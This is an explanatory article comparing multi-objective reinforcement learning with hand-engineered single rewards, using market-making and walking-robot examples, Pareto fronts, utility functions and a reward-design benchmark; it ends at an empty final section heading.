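# Multi-objective reinforcement learning as an alternative to hand-weighted rewards in trading and control

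## Rewards, sub-goals and trade-offs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning deals with agents that have several sub-goals, or objectives, at once. For example, a trading program should make money without holding too much stock, and a walking robot should move fast without draining its battery. These sub-goals conflict, so someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. The common practice is reward engineering, in which a designer combines all the sub-goals into a single reward and tunes it by hand. Multi-objective methods keep a separate reward for each sub-goal and settle the trade-off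 in other ways.

### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its situation, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities the agent usually does not know, and the agent receives a reward. This setup is called a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It may always pick the same action in a given state, or it may draw one at random with fixed probabilities.

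The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode such as one trading day. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 if it comes at once, 9 if it comes one step later, and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. Since both the market and the policy may involve chance, the agent usually tries to maximise the expected return, which is the average over many episodes.

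Many learning methods work through a value function, or Q-function. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the future return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. An agent with a good Q-function can act well simply by picking the action with the highest value. One classic method, Q-learning, improves the estimate after every step by the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

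Here s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small learning rate. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best value in the new state is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The reward and the discounted best value add up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 6.4, to 5.14. A table can hold an estimate for every state and action in a small problem, while large problems use a neural network that takes the state as input and estimates the values.

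*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process with the same states, actions and transition probabilities as a single-objective one, but with a vector reward that has one component for each of two or more objectives. Returns and Q-values then become vectors as well.

Policies can always be ranked when the value of each is a single number, but often not when it is a vector, because one policy may do better on profit and another on inventory. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) explain in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that vector values give only a partial ordering, and that the optimal policy cannot be identified without further information about how to prioritise the objectives.

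### What a market maker does

Most modern exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, a record of all standing offers to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers (the bid) and the lowest price a seller accepts (the ask), and the mid-price is halfway between them. A market maker is a trader that keeps standing offers to both buy and sell, so that others can trade when they want to, and earns its income mainly from the spread.

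In an invented example, the mid-price of a share is $100.00, and a market maker bids $99.95 and asks $100.05. One customer sells it 100 shares and another buys 100 shares from it. The maker has earned 10 cents a share, or $10 in all, and holds no shares.

Dealers seldom buy and sell at the same moment, as *Algorithmic market making in dealer markets with hedging and market impact* (2021) points out. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) describes the case in which only one of the market maker's two quotes is filled. The maker is then left with inventory, which is positive when it has bought shares that it has not yet sold and negative when it has sold more than it has bought. Spooner and Savani (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, treat inventory risk, the danger of building up a bad position and losing money on it, as what makes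 market making hard.

To see the size of the risk, suppose that only the customer who wanted to sell turned up. The maker has paid $9,995 and holds 100 shares. Traders measure such a position by its mark-to-market value, which is cash plus holdings valued at current prices. If the mid-price falls to $99.50, the shares are worth $9,950 and the mark-to-market value is minus $45. If the mid-price rises to $100.50, the value is plus $55. Either amount is more than four times the $10 that the maker set out to earn.

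A maker has two standard ways to reduce its inventory. It can skew its quotes, for instance by lowering both prices to attract buyers and put off sellers, and then wait. Or it can hedge, which here means immediately trading with other dealers to offset some or all of the position. As Barzykin, Bergault and Guéant (2021) explain in *Market making by an FX dealer*, hedging gives better control over the position but brings transaction costs and may move the market. In the example, suppose the maker immediately sells 50 of its 100 shares to another dealer for $99.93 each. It loses $1 on those shares, but the later price swing affects only the remaining 50, so the day ends at minus $23.50 or plus $26.50 instead of minus $45 or plus $55.

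Holding inventory can also be profitable. Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, trained an agent in a simulated market and found that it learned to skew its quotes and, when prices were drifting upwards, to keep a positive inventory. Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*, list two sources of profit for a market maker, the spread and changes in the price of its inventory. Rewarding an agent only for profit therefore gives it a reason to hold inventory that a desk also concerned with risk may not want.

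Market making translates fairly directly into states, actions and rewards. In the doctoral thesis *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) describes the state with ten numbers, including the current inventory, the latest change in the mid-price and the market's current spread. For each action, the agent picks one of eleven settings for its buying spread and one of eleven for its selling spread, each relative to the market's spread, and hedges 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its inventory, which gives 11 × 11 × 5 = 605 possible actions. In the thesis's basic version, the reward at each step is the earnings from the spread, plus the gain or loss on the inventory as the mid-price moves, minus the cost of hedging.

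Such a reward tracks mark-to-market value and has no term for how much stock the agent holds. Inventory affects the reward only through gains and losses, so an agent that holds stock recklessly all day still scores well if the price happens to move in its favor. A designer who wants low inventory as a sub-goal has to measure it separately, for instance with a second reward equal to minus the number of shares held at each step.

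*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) shows in simulations that the trade-off between profit and inventory risk depends on the market as well as on the inventory penalty. The paper compares agents trained on ten-minute sessions with two rewards. The first combines cash flow and the change in inventory value, and the second also subtracts a small penalty for every lot held (a lot is the smallest unit that can change hands). In a market of traders who order at random, with an agent that could place at most two lots at a time, the penalty cut the mean cash flow by about a quarter, from 7.95 to 6.03 in the paper's normalised units. It cut the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results vary, by about two thirds, from 8.20 to 2.81. When the simulation also included traders who respond to imbalances between buy and sell orders, the same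 penalty had a much smaller effect, reducing the mean from 9.55 to 9.11 and the standard deviation from 3.05 to 2.20.

### Four policies and how to compare them

In a smaller, invented example, four finished policies for the same market maker each have two scores, averaged over many trading days. The first is daily profit in thousands of dollars. The second is the average size of the inventory in hundreds of shares, with a minus sign so that a higher number is better on both scores.

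| Policy | Profit | Minus inventory | Style of trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −8 | Trades a lot, hardly hedges |
| B | 6 | −2 | Hedges almost everything |
| C | 7.5 | −5 | Hedges about half |
| D | 5 | −6 | Hedges at the wrong moments |

One policy Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Policy B dominates D because it earns more (6 against 5) and holds less inventory (2 against 6), so nobody who wants high profit and low inventory would choose D over B. C also dominates D, but A does not because it holds more inventory than D, even though it earns twice as much.

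None of A, B and C dominates another, because every gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other. Moving from B to C adds 1.5 to profit but also 3 to inventory, and moving from C to A adds 2.5 to profit and another 3 to inventory. These three undominated outcomes form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes that no available policy can improve on one objective without doing worse on another. In realistic problems the front often has infinitely many points, especially when a policy may choose its actions at random.

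The front narrows the choice to A, B and C and goes no further. To pick one of them, a user needs some way of turning two scores into one. The simplest is a weighted sum, or linear scalarisation: multiply each score by a fixed weight and add the results. By convention the weights are positive and sum to 1. With 0.5 on each score, A comes to 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, B to 2, C to 1.25 and D to −0.5, so B wins. With 0.8 on profit and 0.2 on inventory, A comes to 6.4, B to 4.4, C to 5 and D to 2.8, and A wins. The weights act as an exchange rate. Equal weights mean that an extra thousand dollars a day just makes up for holding another hundred shares, and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 mean that it makes up for four hundred. (Which policies a weighted sum can pick out at all, whatever the weights, is a separate matter.)

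Roijers and colleagues explain that, with a weighted sum, weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same total as adding up each objective first and weighting at the end. Once the weights are known, the vector problem therefore becomes an ordinary problem with one reward, and standard methods such as Q-learning apply.

The weighted sum is one kind of utility function, which gives the worth to the user of a combination of objective values. Utility functions can also be nonlinear. Suppose a trading desk is indifferent to inventory up to 5 but subtracts 2 from the profit for every unit above that. A then scores 10 − 6 = 4, B scores 6, C scores 7.5 and D scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the desk chooses C. Roijers and colleagues require only that a utility function be monotonically increasing, meaning that if a policy is at least as good as another on every objective, its utility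 must not be lower. For any such function, a user who knows the whole front never needs to consider a dominated policy.

Researchers often need to evaluate a whole set of policies, for instance when two algorithms have each produced a front. A common measure is the hypervolume, the area (with three or more objectives, the volume) of objective space that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With a reference point of (0, −10), meaning no profit and an inventory of 10, each policy covers a rectangle from that point to its own scores. A's rectangle is 10 wide and 2 high, with an area of 20, and B's is 6 wide and 8 high, with an area of 48. They overlap by 6 × 2 = 12, so together they cover 56. C's rectangle is 7.5 wide and 5 high, but A and B already cover most of it. The new part is 1.5 wide and 3 high, which adds 4.5 and brings the hypervolume to 60.5. D adds nothing because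 its rectangle lies inside B's.

Hypervolume depends on an arbitrary choice of reference point. With (0, −10), removing A from the set reduces hypervolume by 5. With (0, −20), removing A reduces it by 30, while C's contribution stays at 4.5, even though no policy has changed. Hayes and colleagues object more broadly that hypervolume does not correspond to anything a user values. A new policy at the far end of the range can raise it a lot without interesting any user, while a useful policy close to existing ones raises it very little.

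### The same structure in a walking robot

The same vocabulary applies to control problems with little change. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) uses simulated walking robots as test cases. The state typically includes the torso's position and velocity, the joints' angles and how fast they are turning, and readings from contact sensors. An action is a set of torques, one for each joint. Most of the robots have two rewards. The speed reward is the forward velocity. The energy reward is minus the sum of the squared torques, plus a constant, so a gait that doubles every torque incurs four times the penalty. Both rewards also include a bonus for staying "alive", which in walking tasks usually means not falling over.

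Speed and energy efficiency conflict here much as profit and inventory do for the market maker. *Meta-Learning for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which used a similar pair of rewards, states that no policy can optimise both at once. The result is again a front, from a slow walk that uses little energy to a fast one that uses more, and the preferred point on it can change. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that fast movement may suit a robot with plenty of energy, while a careful gait may suit one that is running low.

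A problem can have more than two objectives. In *MO-Playground*, Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for a simulated humanoid on six objectives, including efficiency, smoothness of movement and arm swing. The definitions of dominance and the front are the same for six objectives, but the front has too many dimensions to draw on a page, and a user who wants a weighted sum has to choose six weights.

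## The case for a single engineered reward

Reinforcement learning usually combines several sub-goals into one reward, as Fernández Vicente, Fernández and García (2023) note in *Automated market maker inventory management with deep reinforcement learning*. Much of the approach's popularity comes from its convenience, but its defenders also argue that a single number can express any coherent goal, however many considerations it involves.

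### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis in 2004, as Taha recounts in the conference report *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that all our goals and purposes amount to "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". The signal is the reward, and "scalar" means it is a single number rather than a vector.

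Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further in 2021. In *Reward is Enough* they proposed that intelligence itself, with all its abilities, serves to maximise reward. They also held that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, in which case an agent with several sub-goals needs no theory of its own. (Researchers who work on multi-objective methods replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022).)

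*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what a person's goals must be like for the hypothesis to be true. It treats a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observed and did, over one trading day, for example. Because chance plays a part, the ranking must also cover gambles, such as a 60% chance of one kind of day and a 40% chance of another. The paper proves that a suitable reward exists if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

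1. Completeness: a trading desk can compare any two gambles. It may be indifferent between them, but it cannot decline to compare.
2. Transitivity: if the desk prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
3. Independence: if the desk prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin flip between X and Z to the same flip between Y and Z, whatever Z is.
4. Continuity: if the desk ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
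5. Temporal γ-indifference: placing the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The factor may depend on that step but not on what follows it.

The first four conditions guarantee a utility for every whole history. A designer could then define the reward at each step as the change in utility, but that reward might depend on everything since the opening bell. The fifth condition removes the dependence on the past. With it, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is

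u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

This is the ordinary discounted return, except that the discount factor may vary from step to step. The reward r(t) is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest observation and action, as standard algorithms assume.

None of the five conditions mentions the number of objectives. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an autonomous taxi that should balance safety, timeliness and energy use. If its designer can rank all the taxi's possible journeys, and all gambles over them, in a way that meets the conditions, then a single reward captures the ranking. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge an earlier proof that vector rewards can express strictly more goals than scalar ones, but answer that each additional goal breaks at least one of the conditions.

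The strength of that answer depends on which condition a goal violates. Few people would defend a goal that violates transitivity, but independence is easier to give up. Suppose a desk wants the highest average profit with an average inventory of at most 5. Day X brings a profit of 6 with an inventory of 4, and day Y brings 10 with an inventory of 6. The desk prefers X because Y breaks the limit. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each of these days and an idle day with no profit and no inventory. The gamble with X averages a profit of 3 and an inventory of 2, and the gamble with Y averages 5 and 3. Both gambles respect the limit, so the desk prefers the one with Y, and its preference has reversed. Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that constraints on averages can violate independence, and a similar one for continuity. A risk manager might well set such a limit,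 but the reward hypothesis holds only if an objective with that limit doesn't count as a goal.

Other apparent counterexamples are easy to fix. In one that Bowling and colleagues discuss, an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing whichever number did not come up always gives a total of 1. A user who subtracts, say, three times the variance from the mean scores the first policy at 0.75 and the second at 1. But an agent whose state does not record the first number cannot follow the second policy, and no reward that depends only on that state can change this. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth condition and recommend adding the missing information to the state.

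Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had earlier found tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one, the designer wants the agent to take different actions in two situations, but does not mind which of the two available actions it takes in which situation. A richer state solves this problem too. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists for a given task and, if so, construct it.

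These results guarantee that a reward exists for any well-behaved ranking, but people rarely have such a ranking written down. The reward can be any function of what the designer observes, not necessarily a fixed weighted sum of the available profit and inventory figures, and much of reward engineering is a search for a better function.

### One algorithm, one policy, one trade-off

The practical argument for a single reward is that the designer can use an existing algorithm and its software and change only the reward function. A deep Q-network (DQN), for example, is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of values. For a market maker with 605 possible actions, the network outputs 605 values, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. If profit and inventory had separate values, the network would output 1,210, and the agent would need an added rule for comparing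 pairs of values before it could choose an action.

A single policy also requires less testing. In the market-making experiments described below, one test run for one setting covers 150 simulated two-hour sessions, or 300 hours of trading. A desk with a front of ten policies has to test each one less thoroughly than it would a single policy, or do ten times as much testing.

A desk must choose one policy to deploy, because a market maker can post only one pair of quotes at a time. In the earlier example with policies A, B and C, a desk that runs B instead of A gives up $4,000 a day to hold 600 fewer shares on average, so it has accepted an exchange rate between profit and inventory even if it never wrote one down. A defender of the single reward would argue that the desk should set this rate first and train only the policy it will use. The argument is strong when the desk knows its rate in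 advance, but weaker when the desk needs to see how much profit it would give up by holding less inventory before it can decide.

### Engineering a market maker's reward

Fernández Vicente and colleagues find that many earlier designs for learning market makers rewarded only profit, ignoring inventory risk. Others subtracted a penalty at every step, based either on the whole inventory or only on changes in it, and some penalised the inventory left at the end of the session. The penalty per lot in Cheridito and Weiss's simulations, for example, applies to the whole inventory.

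Spooner and Savani instead changed how the reward counts profit. They built a simulator from eight months of order-book data on ten securities and first tried the natural reward, the step-by-step change in mark-to-market value. It often made learning unstable and did not give the best results. They attributed the trouble to speculation, since this reward counts profit from guessing the direction of prices the same as profit from earning the spread. They therefore dampened the part of the reward that comes from price moves.

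Suppose the market maker holds 100 shares and the price moves by 50 cents, for a gain or loss of $50. Symmetric dampening with a factor of 0.1 turns this into a reward of plus or minus $45. Asymmetric dampening reduces only the gain, so the reward is plus $45 or minus $50. If both moves are equally likely, the average reward is zero under the symmetric version and minus $2.50 under the asymmetric one. The asymmetric version therefore acts as a mild inventory penalty that grows with the position and the size of price moves. Spooner and Savani found that it made learning more stable and produced higher and more consistent returns.

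Fernández Vicente compares this reward with three others in his thesis. All four draw on the parts of his basic reward: the earnings from the spread (E), the gain or loss on inventory (G) and the cost of hedging (H). The four rewards at each step are:

- Spread profit only: E − H
- Full inventory penalty: E − H − 0.15 × |inventory|
- Asymmetrically dampened profit: E + G − H − max(0, 0.1 × G)
- Adaptive penalty: E + G − H − AIIF × min(|R|, |R × inventory / threshold|)

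The first reward leaves out price moves. (The thesis labels it "PnL", for profit and loss, but Spooner and Savani use that name for the natural reward, which includes G.) An agent trained on it loses no reward when its inventory falls in value but pays every time it hedges, so it has an incentive to let inventory build up. The second reward subtracts 0.15 at every step for each share held long or short, regardless of price moves.

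The adaptive penalty needs more explanation. Its inventory and threshold are averages over recent steps. The threshold is the amount of stock the maker may hold, given its cash:

threshold = DITF × |cash / recent average mid-price|

The designer sets the Dynamic Inventory Threshold Factor (DITF), which stays at 0.5 in the experiments. At a share price of $1,000, a market maker with $100,000 in cash could buy 100 shares, so its threshold is 0.5 × 100 = 50 shares. The threshold rises as its cash grows. Fernández Vicente argues that a maker with 80% of its wealth in cash can afford to take on more stock, while one with 20% in cash should be careful, and that a fixed penalty treats the two alike.

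AIIF, the Alpha Inventory Impact Factor, scales the penalty. The printed formula uses R, the total reward, to calculate the penalty that is itself part of R. The formula is workable if that R is read as the reward before the penalty, E + G − H. Suppose this reward is $10 on one step and AIIF is 0.2. With 25 shares, half the threshold, the penalty is 0.2 × $5 = $1, and the agent receives $9. With 50 shares the penalty is $2, and the agent receives $8. The penalty is still $2 with 500 shares, because the minimum in the formula caps it. On a step that loses $10, the same penalties increase the loss to $11 or $12.

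An agent at or above its threshold therefore gets 80% of every gain and 120% of every loss. This discourages risky positions more strongly than asymmetric dampening does. The $50 gamble now gives a reward of plus $40 or minus $60, an average of minus $10. When AIIF rises to 1, an agent at its threshold gets no reward for a profitable step and is penalized twice the loss on a losing one. At 5, a profit of $10 becomes a reward of minus $40, so the agent does better to stay well below the threshold or hardly trade.

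The threshold depends on the maker's cash, but the agent's state in these experiments does not include cash. This is a weakness in the design because the agent cannot observe the threshold that affects its reward, much as the agent in the earlier example could not see its first number.

### The benchmark

Fernández Vicente trained seven agents, one on each of the first three rewards and four on the adaptive penalty with different values of AIIF. All seven used the same kind of DQN, states and actions, so only the reward differed. They traded in ABIDES, a simulator in which many programmed traders together determine the price. Fifty simulated investors placed random orders, always with the market maker offering the narrowest spread. Each learning agent had two rivals. One chose its spreads and hedges at random at every step, and the other chose them at random once per session. After training,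 the agents traded in 150 new sessions. In the results, value means mark-to-market value in thousands, from a start of 10,000.

| Reward | Change in value | Average value | Average inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread profit only | −0.53% | 8,338 | 16,569 |
| Full inventory penalty | 1.02% | 10,107 | −32 |
| Asymmetrically dampened profit | 17.27% | 11,672 | 2,975 |
| Adaptive penalty, AIIF = 0.2 | 28.05% | 12,833 | −183 |
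| Adaptive penalty, AIIF = 0.5 | 15.27% | 11,688 | 199 |
| Adaptive penalty, AIIF = 0.8 | 3.69% | 10,358 | −40 |
| Adaptive penalty, AIIF = 1 | 1.72% | 10,176 | −8 |

The adaptive penalty at 0.2 earned the most and kept average inventory far below that of the dampened reward. The spread-only agent lost money and accumulated a huge position, as its incentives would suggest. The size of its loss is unclear because its average value of 8,338, about 17% below the start, is hard to reconcile with a change of −0.53%. The inventory averages are signed, so periods of holding stock and owing it cancel out, and −183 does not mean that the agent typically held a position of that size.

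Nearly all of the improvement in profit from −0.53% to 28.05% comes from including the gain or loss on inventory in the reward, rather than from the penalty. In a separate test with the same setup, Fernández Vicente set AIIF to 0, which removes the inventory penalty and leaves E + G − H. That agent gained 24.50%, and its reward differs from the spread-only one only in the gain or loss on inventory. The penalty had a clearer effect on inventory, which swung widely at an AIIF of 0 and stayed in a narrower band as the factor rose.

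The result at 0 also fits poorly with Spooner and Savani's finding. In their simulator, asymmetric dampening beat the natural reward, while here the natural reward, minus hedging costs, gained more than the dampened one (24.50% against 17.27%). The two studies used different markets and learning methods, and the better reward may well depend on both.

The comparison also favors the adaptive penalty. Fernández Vicente tested it at several strengths, but gave the full inventory penalty and the dampened reward one coefficient each, taken from earlier papers with different markets. A charge lower than 0.15 per share might have allowed much more profit. The full inventory penalty also omits G, which mattered a lot elsewhere. No agent used the adaptive penalty with a fixed threshold, so the benchmark does not show how much the adaptation to cash contributed.

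Even so, the experiments are fair evidence for reward engineering. Fernández Vicente turned a losing agent into a profitable one, and could make it more or less cautious, by changing the reward formula without changing the learning algorithm. With a stronger penalty, the agent quoted wider spreads, traded less and hedged more of its inventory.

Raising AIIF does not shift the balance between profit and inventory smoothly, though. Moving it from 0.2 to 0.5 nearly halved the gain without bringing average inventory any closer to zero. In the separate tests, the gain fell to 1.72% at an AIIF of 1, rose to 5.60% at 1.5 and fell again to 0.85% at 2. Some of this may be noise from training, but a designer who wants a particular balance cannot work out the right setting from the formula alone and has to train an agent to see what balance a setting produces.

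Fernández Vicente names the resulting cost as a limitation of his method. Each setting needs its own trained agent before trading starts, and the designer has to know the user's utility function in advance. Every training run in the main experiments took about 612,000 updates of the neural network, and the ten values of AIIF he tried required ten agents. If the desk's appetite for risk changes afterwards, it needs an agent already trained for the new preference, or another round of training. (The same thesis goes on to build a multi-objective agent for this market.)

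## The case for keeping the sub-goals separate

Both sides of this debate accept that an agent ends up following one policy. The utility-based approach of Roijers and colleagues assumes that someone picks that policy by converting its vector of values into a single measure of worth, even if only in the user's head. The approach doesn't specify who does this or when. A programmer who engineers a single reward does it before training starts, but if the rewards are kept separate, the user can do it after seeing what different policies achieve.

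The argument for waiting to combine the sub-goals is that they conflict, so no policy is best on all of them, and the best choice depends on the user's utility function. But the user may not know that function when training starts, may change it later, or may find it hard to state without seeing results. The agent should therefore keep the sub-goal rewards separate, because summing them discards information the user will need. Few people dispute that sub-goals conflict or that users differ. The claim that users can't state their utility in advance is more open to question, since it is true of some trading desks and not of others.

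Summing the sub-goals into one reward discards information. Suppose one hour of trading ends with a profit of 5 and an inventory of 3, and another with a profit of 9 and an inventory of 7. If the reward is profit minus 1 for each unit of inventory, both hours earn 2. If the penalty later falls to 0.5, the hours are worth 3.5 and 5.5, but an agent that stored only the two rewards cannot tell them apart. An agent that kept separate values for profit and inventory could immediately recalculate the value of its current policy. Finding the best policy for the new penalty is harder, because that policy may use actions the agent has rarely tried. Vamplew and colleagues therefore want an agent to learn about policies for other possible utilities while it follows the one that suits the current utility.

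A programmer with a single-reward agent could instead log profit and inventory, recompute the rewards and retrain from the log. That can work, but the log then records the sub-goals separately, as a vector reward does.

Hayes and colleagues turn the utility-based approach into a procedure. The designer collects what is known about the user's utility and decides which kinds of policy are acceptable, such as whether the agent may act at random. These determine the set of policies the user could need. The designer then picks an algorithm that finds this set and, if it contains several policies, gives the user a way to choose. Earlier work mostly treated the whole Pareto front as the solution, which can take a great deal of computation to find. A desk that knows it will pay some fixed charge per share needs only the policies that are best for some value of that charge.

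### Which desks need separate rewards

Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which converting the problem to a single reward before training is impossible, impractical or unwise. In one, the utility is a weighted sum but nobody knows the weights until training is over. Their example is a public transport system that balances delays against pollution. The price of pollution credits changes constantly, and computing a new plan every day may take too long.

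For a trading desk, the unknown could be an internal charge for holding stock, announced each morning. Policies A, B and C from the earlier example earn $10,000, $6,000 and $7,500 a day with inventories of 800, 200 and 500 shares. At a charge of $500 per hundred shares, they are worth $6,000, $5,000 and $5,000, so the desk runs A. At $900, they are worth $2,800, $4,200 and $3,000, so it runs B. The choice switches from A to B at about $667. C is not the best choice at any charge, which points to a limit of weighted sums. Because the policies are already trained, the desk only has to redo this simple arithmetic each morning to choose one.

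A single reward can also handle a charge that changes from day to day. The designer can add the day's charge to the agent's state and subtract it in the reward, so that one ordinary agent learns to trade under every charge. The designer must foresee the range of charges and train the agent across it. This approach is similar to what multi-objective researchers do when they give a policy the weights as an input.

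Sometimes nobody can state the weights even after training. Roijers and colleagues call this case decision support. In their example, a committee disagrees about how much it matters that a new train line would spoil a beautiful view. They argue that estimating the loss from the fall in nearby house prices forces people to express their preferences in an unnatural way, and that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. Similarly, the head of trading and the risk manager may never agree on a price for holding a hundred shares, but they might still settle on C within minutes if they saw the results for A, B and C.

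Supporters of a single reward can reply that people can supply it directly. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) suggests that human feedback can express even goals of the "I'll know it when I see it" kind. The risk manager could rate simulated trading days instead of writing a formula, and the agent could maximise the ratings. But the ratings combine profit and inventory just as a weighted sum does, so if the manager's preferences changed, the agent would need new ratings and more training.

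The remaining situation in the survey by Roijers and colleagues is one where the utility is known but not linear. Suppose a desk accepts a total inventory of 5 over the day and subtracts 2 from its profit for every unit above that. The morning and afternoon each bring a profit of 4 and add 4 to the inventory. Calculated separately, each half-day has a utility of 4, for a sum of 8. But the full day's inventory is 8, which is 3 over the limit, so its true utility is 8 − (2 × 3) = 2. Adding up the utility of each step gives the wrong answer, and Q-learning relies on adding up rewards.

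In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider a similar task with a threshold. They argue that an agent with a single reward would have to receive zero until the end of the episode, which slows learning, and would need the running total of each objective in its state. Since the agent would then already have the separate totals, they see little sense in restricting it to the single reward.

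The state does need the running totals, but the designer can give the agent the change in utility after each step instead of waiting until the end, as in the construction by Bowling and colleagues. In the example, the agent receives 4 for the morning and −2 for the afternoon, which add up to the correct 2. A utility that applies to each day separately is therefore a weaker reason for separate rewards than it first appears.

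A stronger reason to keep the sub-goals separate is that the utility may apply to the average day rather than to each day. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer, if flexible, accepts some late days as long as the average is good, but if strict, fines every late arrival. The SER criterion (scalarised expected return) applies the utility to the average outcome, which is what the desk wanted when it limited its average inventory to 5. The ESR criterion (expected scalarised return) applies the utility to each outcome and then averages the results. The two agree when the utility is linear but can favour different policies when it isn't. In their post, Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent whose reward has already been reduced to one number can only pursue ESR.

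Hayes and colleagues add three situations, all of which concern users who learn or change their minds:

- In interactive decision support, the agent asks the user about preferences during training. A risk manager might compare pairs of simulated trading days and say which one is better.
- With a dynamic utility function, preferences change over time. A desk may want less inventory just before the end of a quarter, and the agent should reuse what it has already learned.
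- In review and adjust, the user picks a policy, looks at its results and may choose again. The review may also reveal a missing objective. Hayes and colleagues imagine a city whose traffic agent lowers pollution overall but leaves it high around a school, so the designers add a second pollution objective for sensitive areas. A desk might similarly find that average inventory is low but peaks at the close, and add an objective for overnight holdings.

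Keeping rewards separate helps more when the weights change than when an objective is missing. An agent that never measured overnight holdings has to learn about them from further experience, whether its rewards were separate or combined.

The case for separate rewards is weakest when the utility is known, linear and unlikely to change, because the problem then reduces to ordinary single-reward learning. Hayes and colleagues note that utility is typically linear when every objective is a quantity of something that can be bought or sold on an open market. Roijers and colleagues give a trading agent, rewarded for the gain or loss in its holdings, as an example of a task where a single reward is the most natural choice. A desk with a settled charge for inventory should therefore train one ordinary agent. The one technical advantage Roijers and colleagues still see in separate values is that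 they may be easier to estimate in large problems than the value of the weighted sum.

### Who chooses the trade-off, and who can explain it

Hayes and colleagues call the trial and error of reward engineering "semi-blind", because the designer sees only the few trade-offs that the attempts happen to produce. The first acceptable policy may be far from the best one available. Retraining for each attempt also takes computation that research papers typically leave out.

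Two studies of a wet clutch illustrate the case for keeping the sub-goals separate. In both, a controller moves a piston so that the clutch engages quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used a single reward that covered both aims implicitly and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original. This supports searching widely, but it doesn't prove that the search has to use vector rewards, because an engineer could also have found better policies by training with many different single rewards.

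Their objection about responsibility is harder to answer with more engineering effort. In Fernández Vicente's experiments, changing one penalty factor nearly halved the market maker's gain. A programmer who sets such a factor decides how much profit the desk gives up for caution. Vamplew and colleagues argue that engineers don't own the benefits of a system and may not bear responsibility for it, so the people who own the benefits and bear the responsibility should see the available trade-offs and choose among them.

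A risk manager can tell the programmer which weights to use, but has little idea what a given weight will do before seeing the results. A manager who asks to see agents trained with several weights is already choosing from a set of policies. Separate rewards still leave some decisions to the programmer, such as whether the inventory objective counts shares or dollars, and whether it covers the whole day or only the close.

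Separate values can also help explain a decision. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a robot has smashed a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. An agent with one value function can report only that swerving was worth, say, 3.451 less. Separate values could show that swerving would have made damage to the vase very unlikely but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. The owner can then tell whether the agent overestimated the risk to the dog, which is an error in its estimate, or gave too much weight to a slight bump, which is an error in its utility function.

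The same distinction matters on a trading desk. Suppose a market maker held 800 shares through a price fall, and its value estimates show that hedging would have reduced expected inventory by 600 shares and expected profit by $4,000. If the risk manager thinks hedging would have cost only $1,000, they should have the estimates checked. If they accept the $4,000 estimate but would gladly have paid that much, they should change the trade-off.

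In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview about *Reward is enough*, Sutton says that the explanations people give for their own behaviour are generally made up. That is a reason to distrust explanations given afterwards, but the agent in the desk example used its two numbers to choose its action. Those numbers still don't explain how a neural network arrived at them. A more practical reply is that a designer can train separate predictors of profit and inventory alongside a single-reward agent and use them only for reporting. This would provide much of the explanation without changing the reward, but the system would still have to learn the separate values.

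### Is there such a thing as a multi-objective problem?

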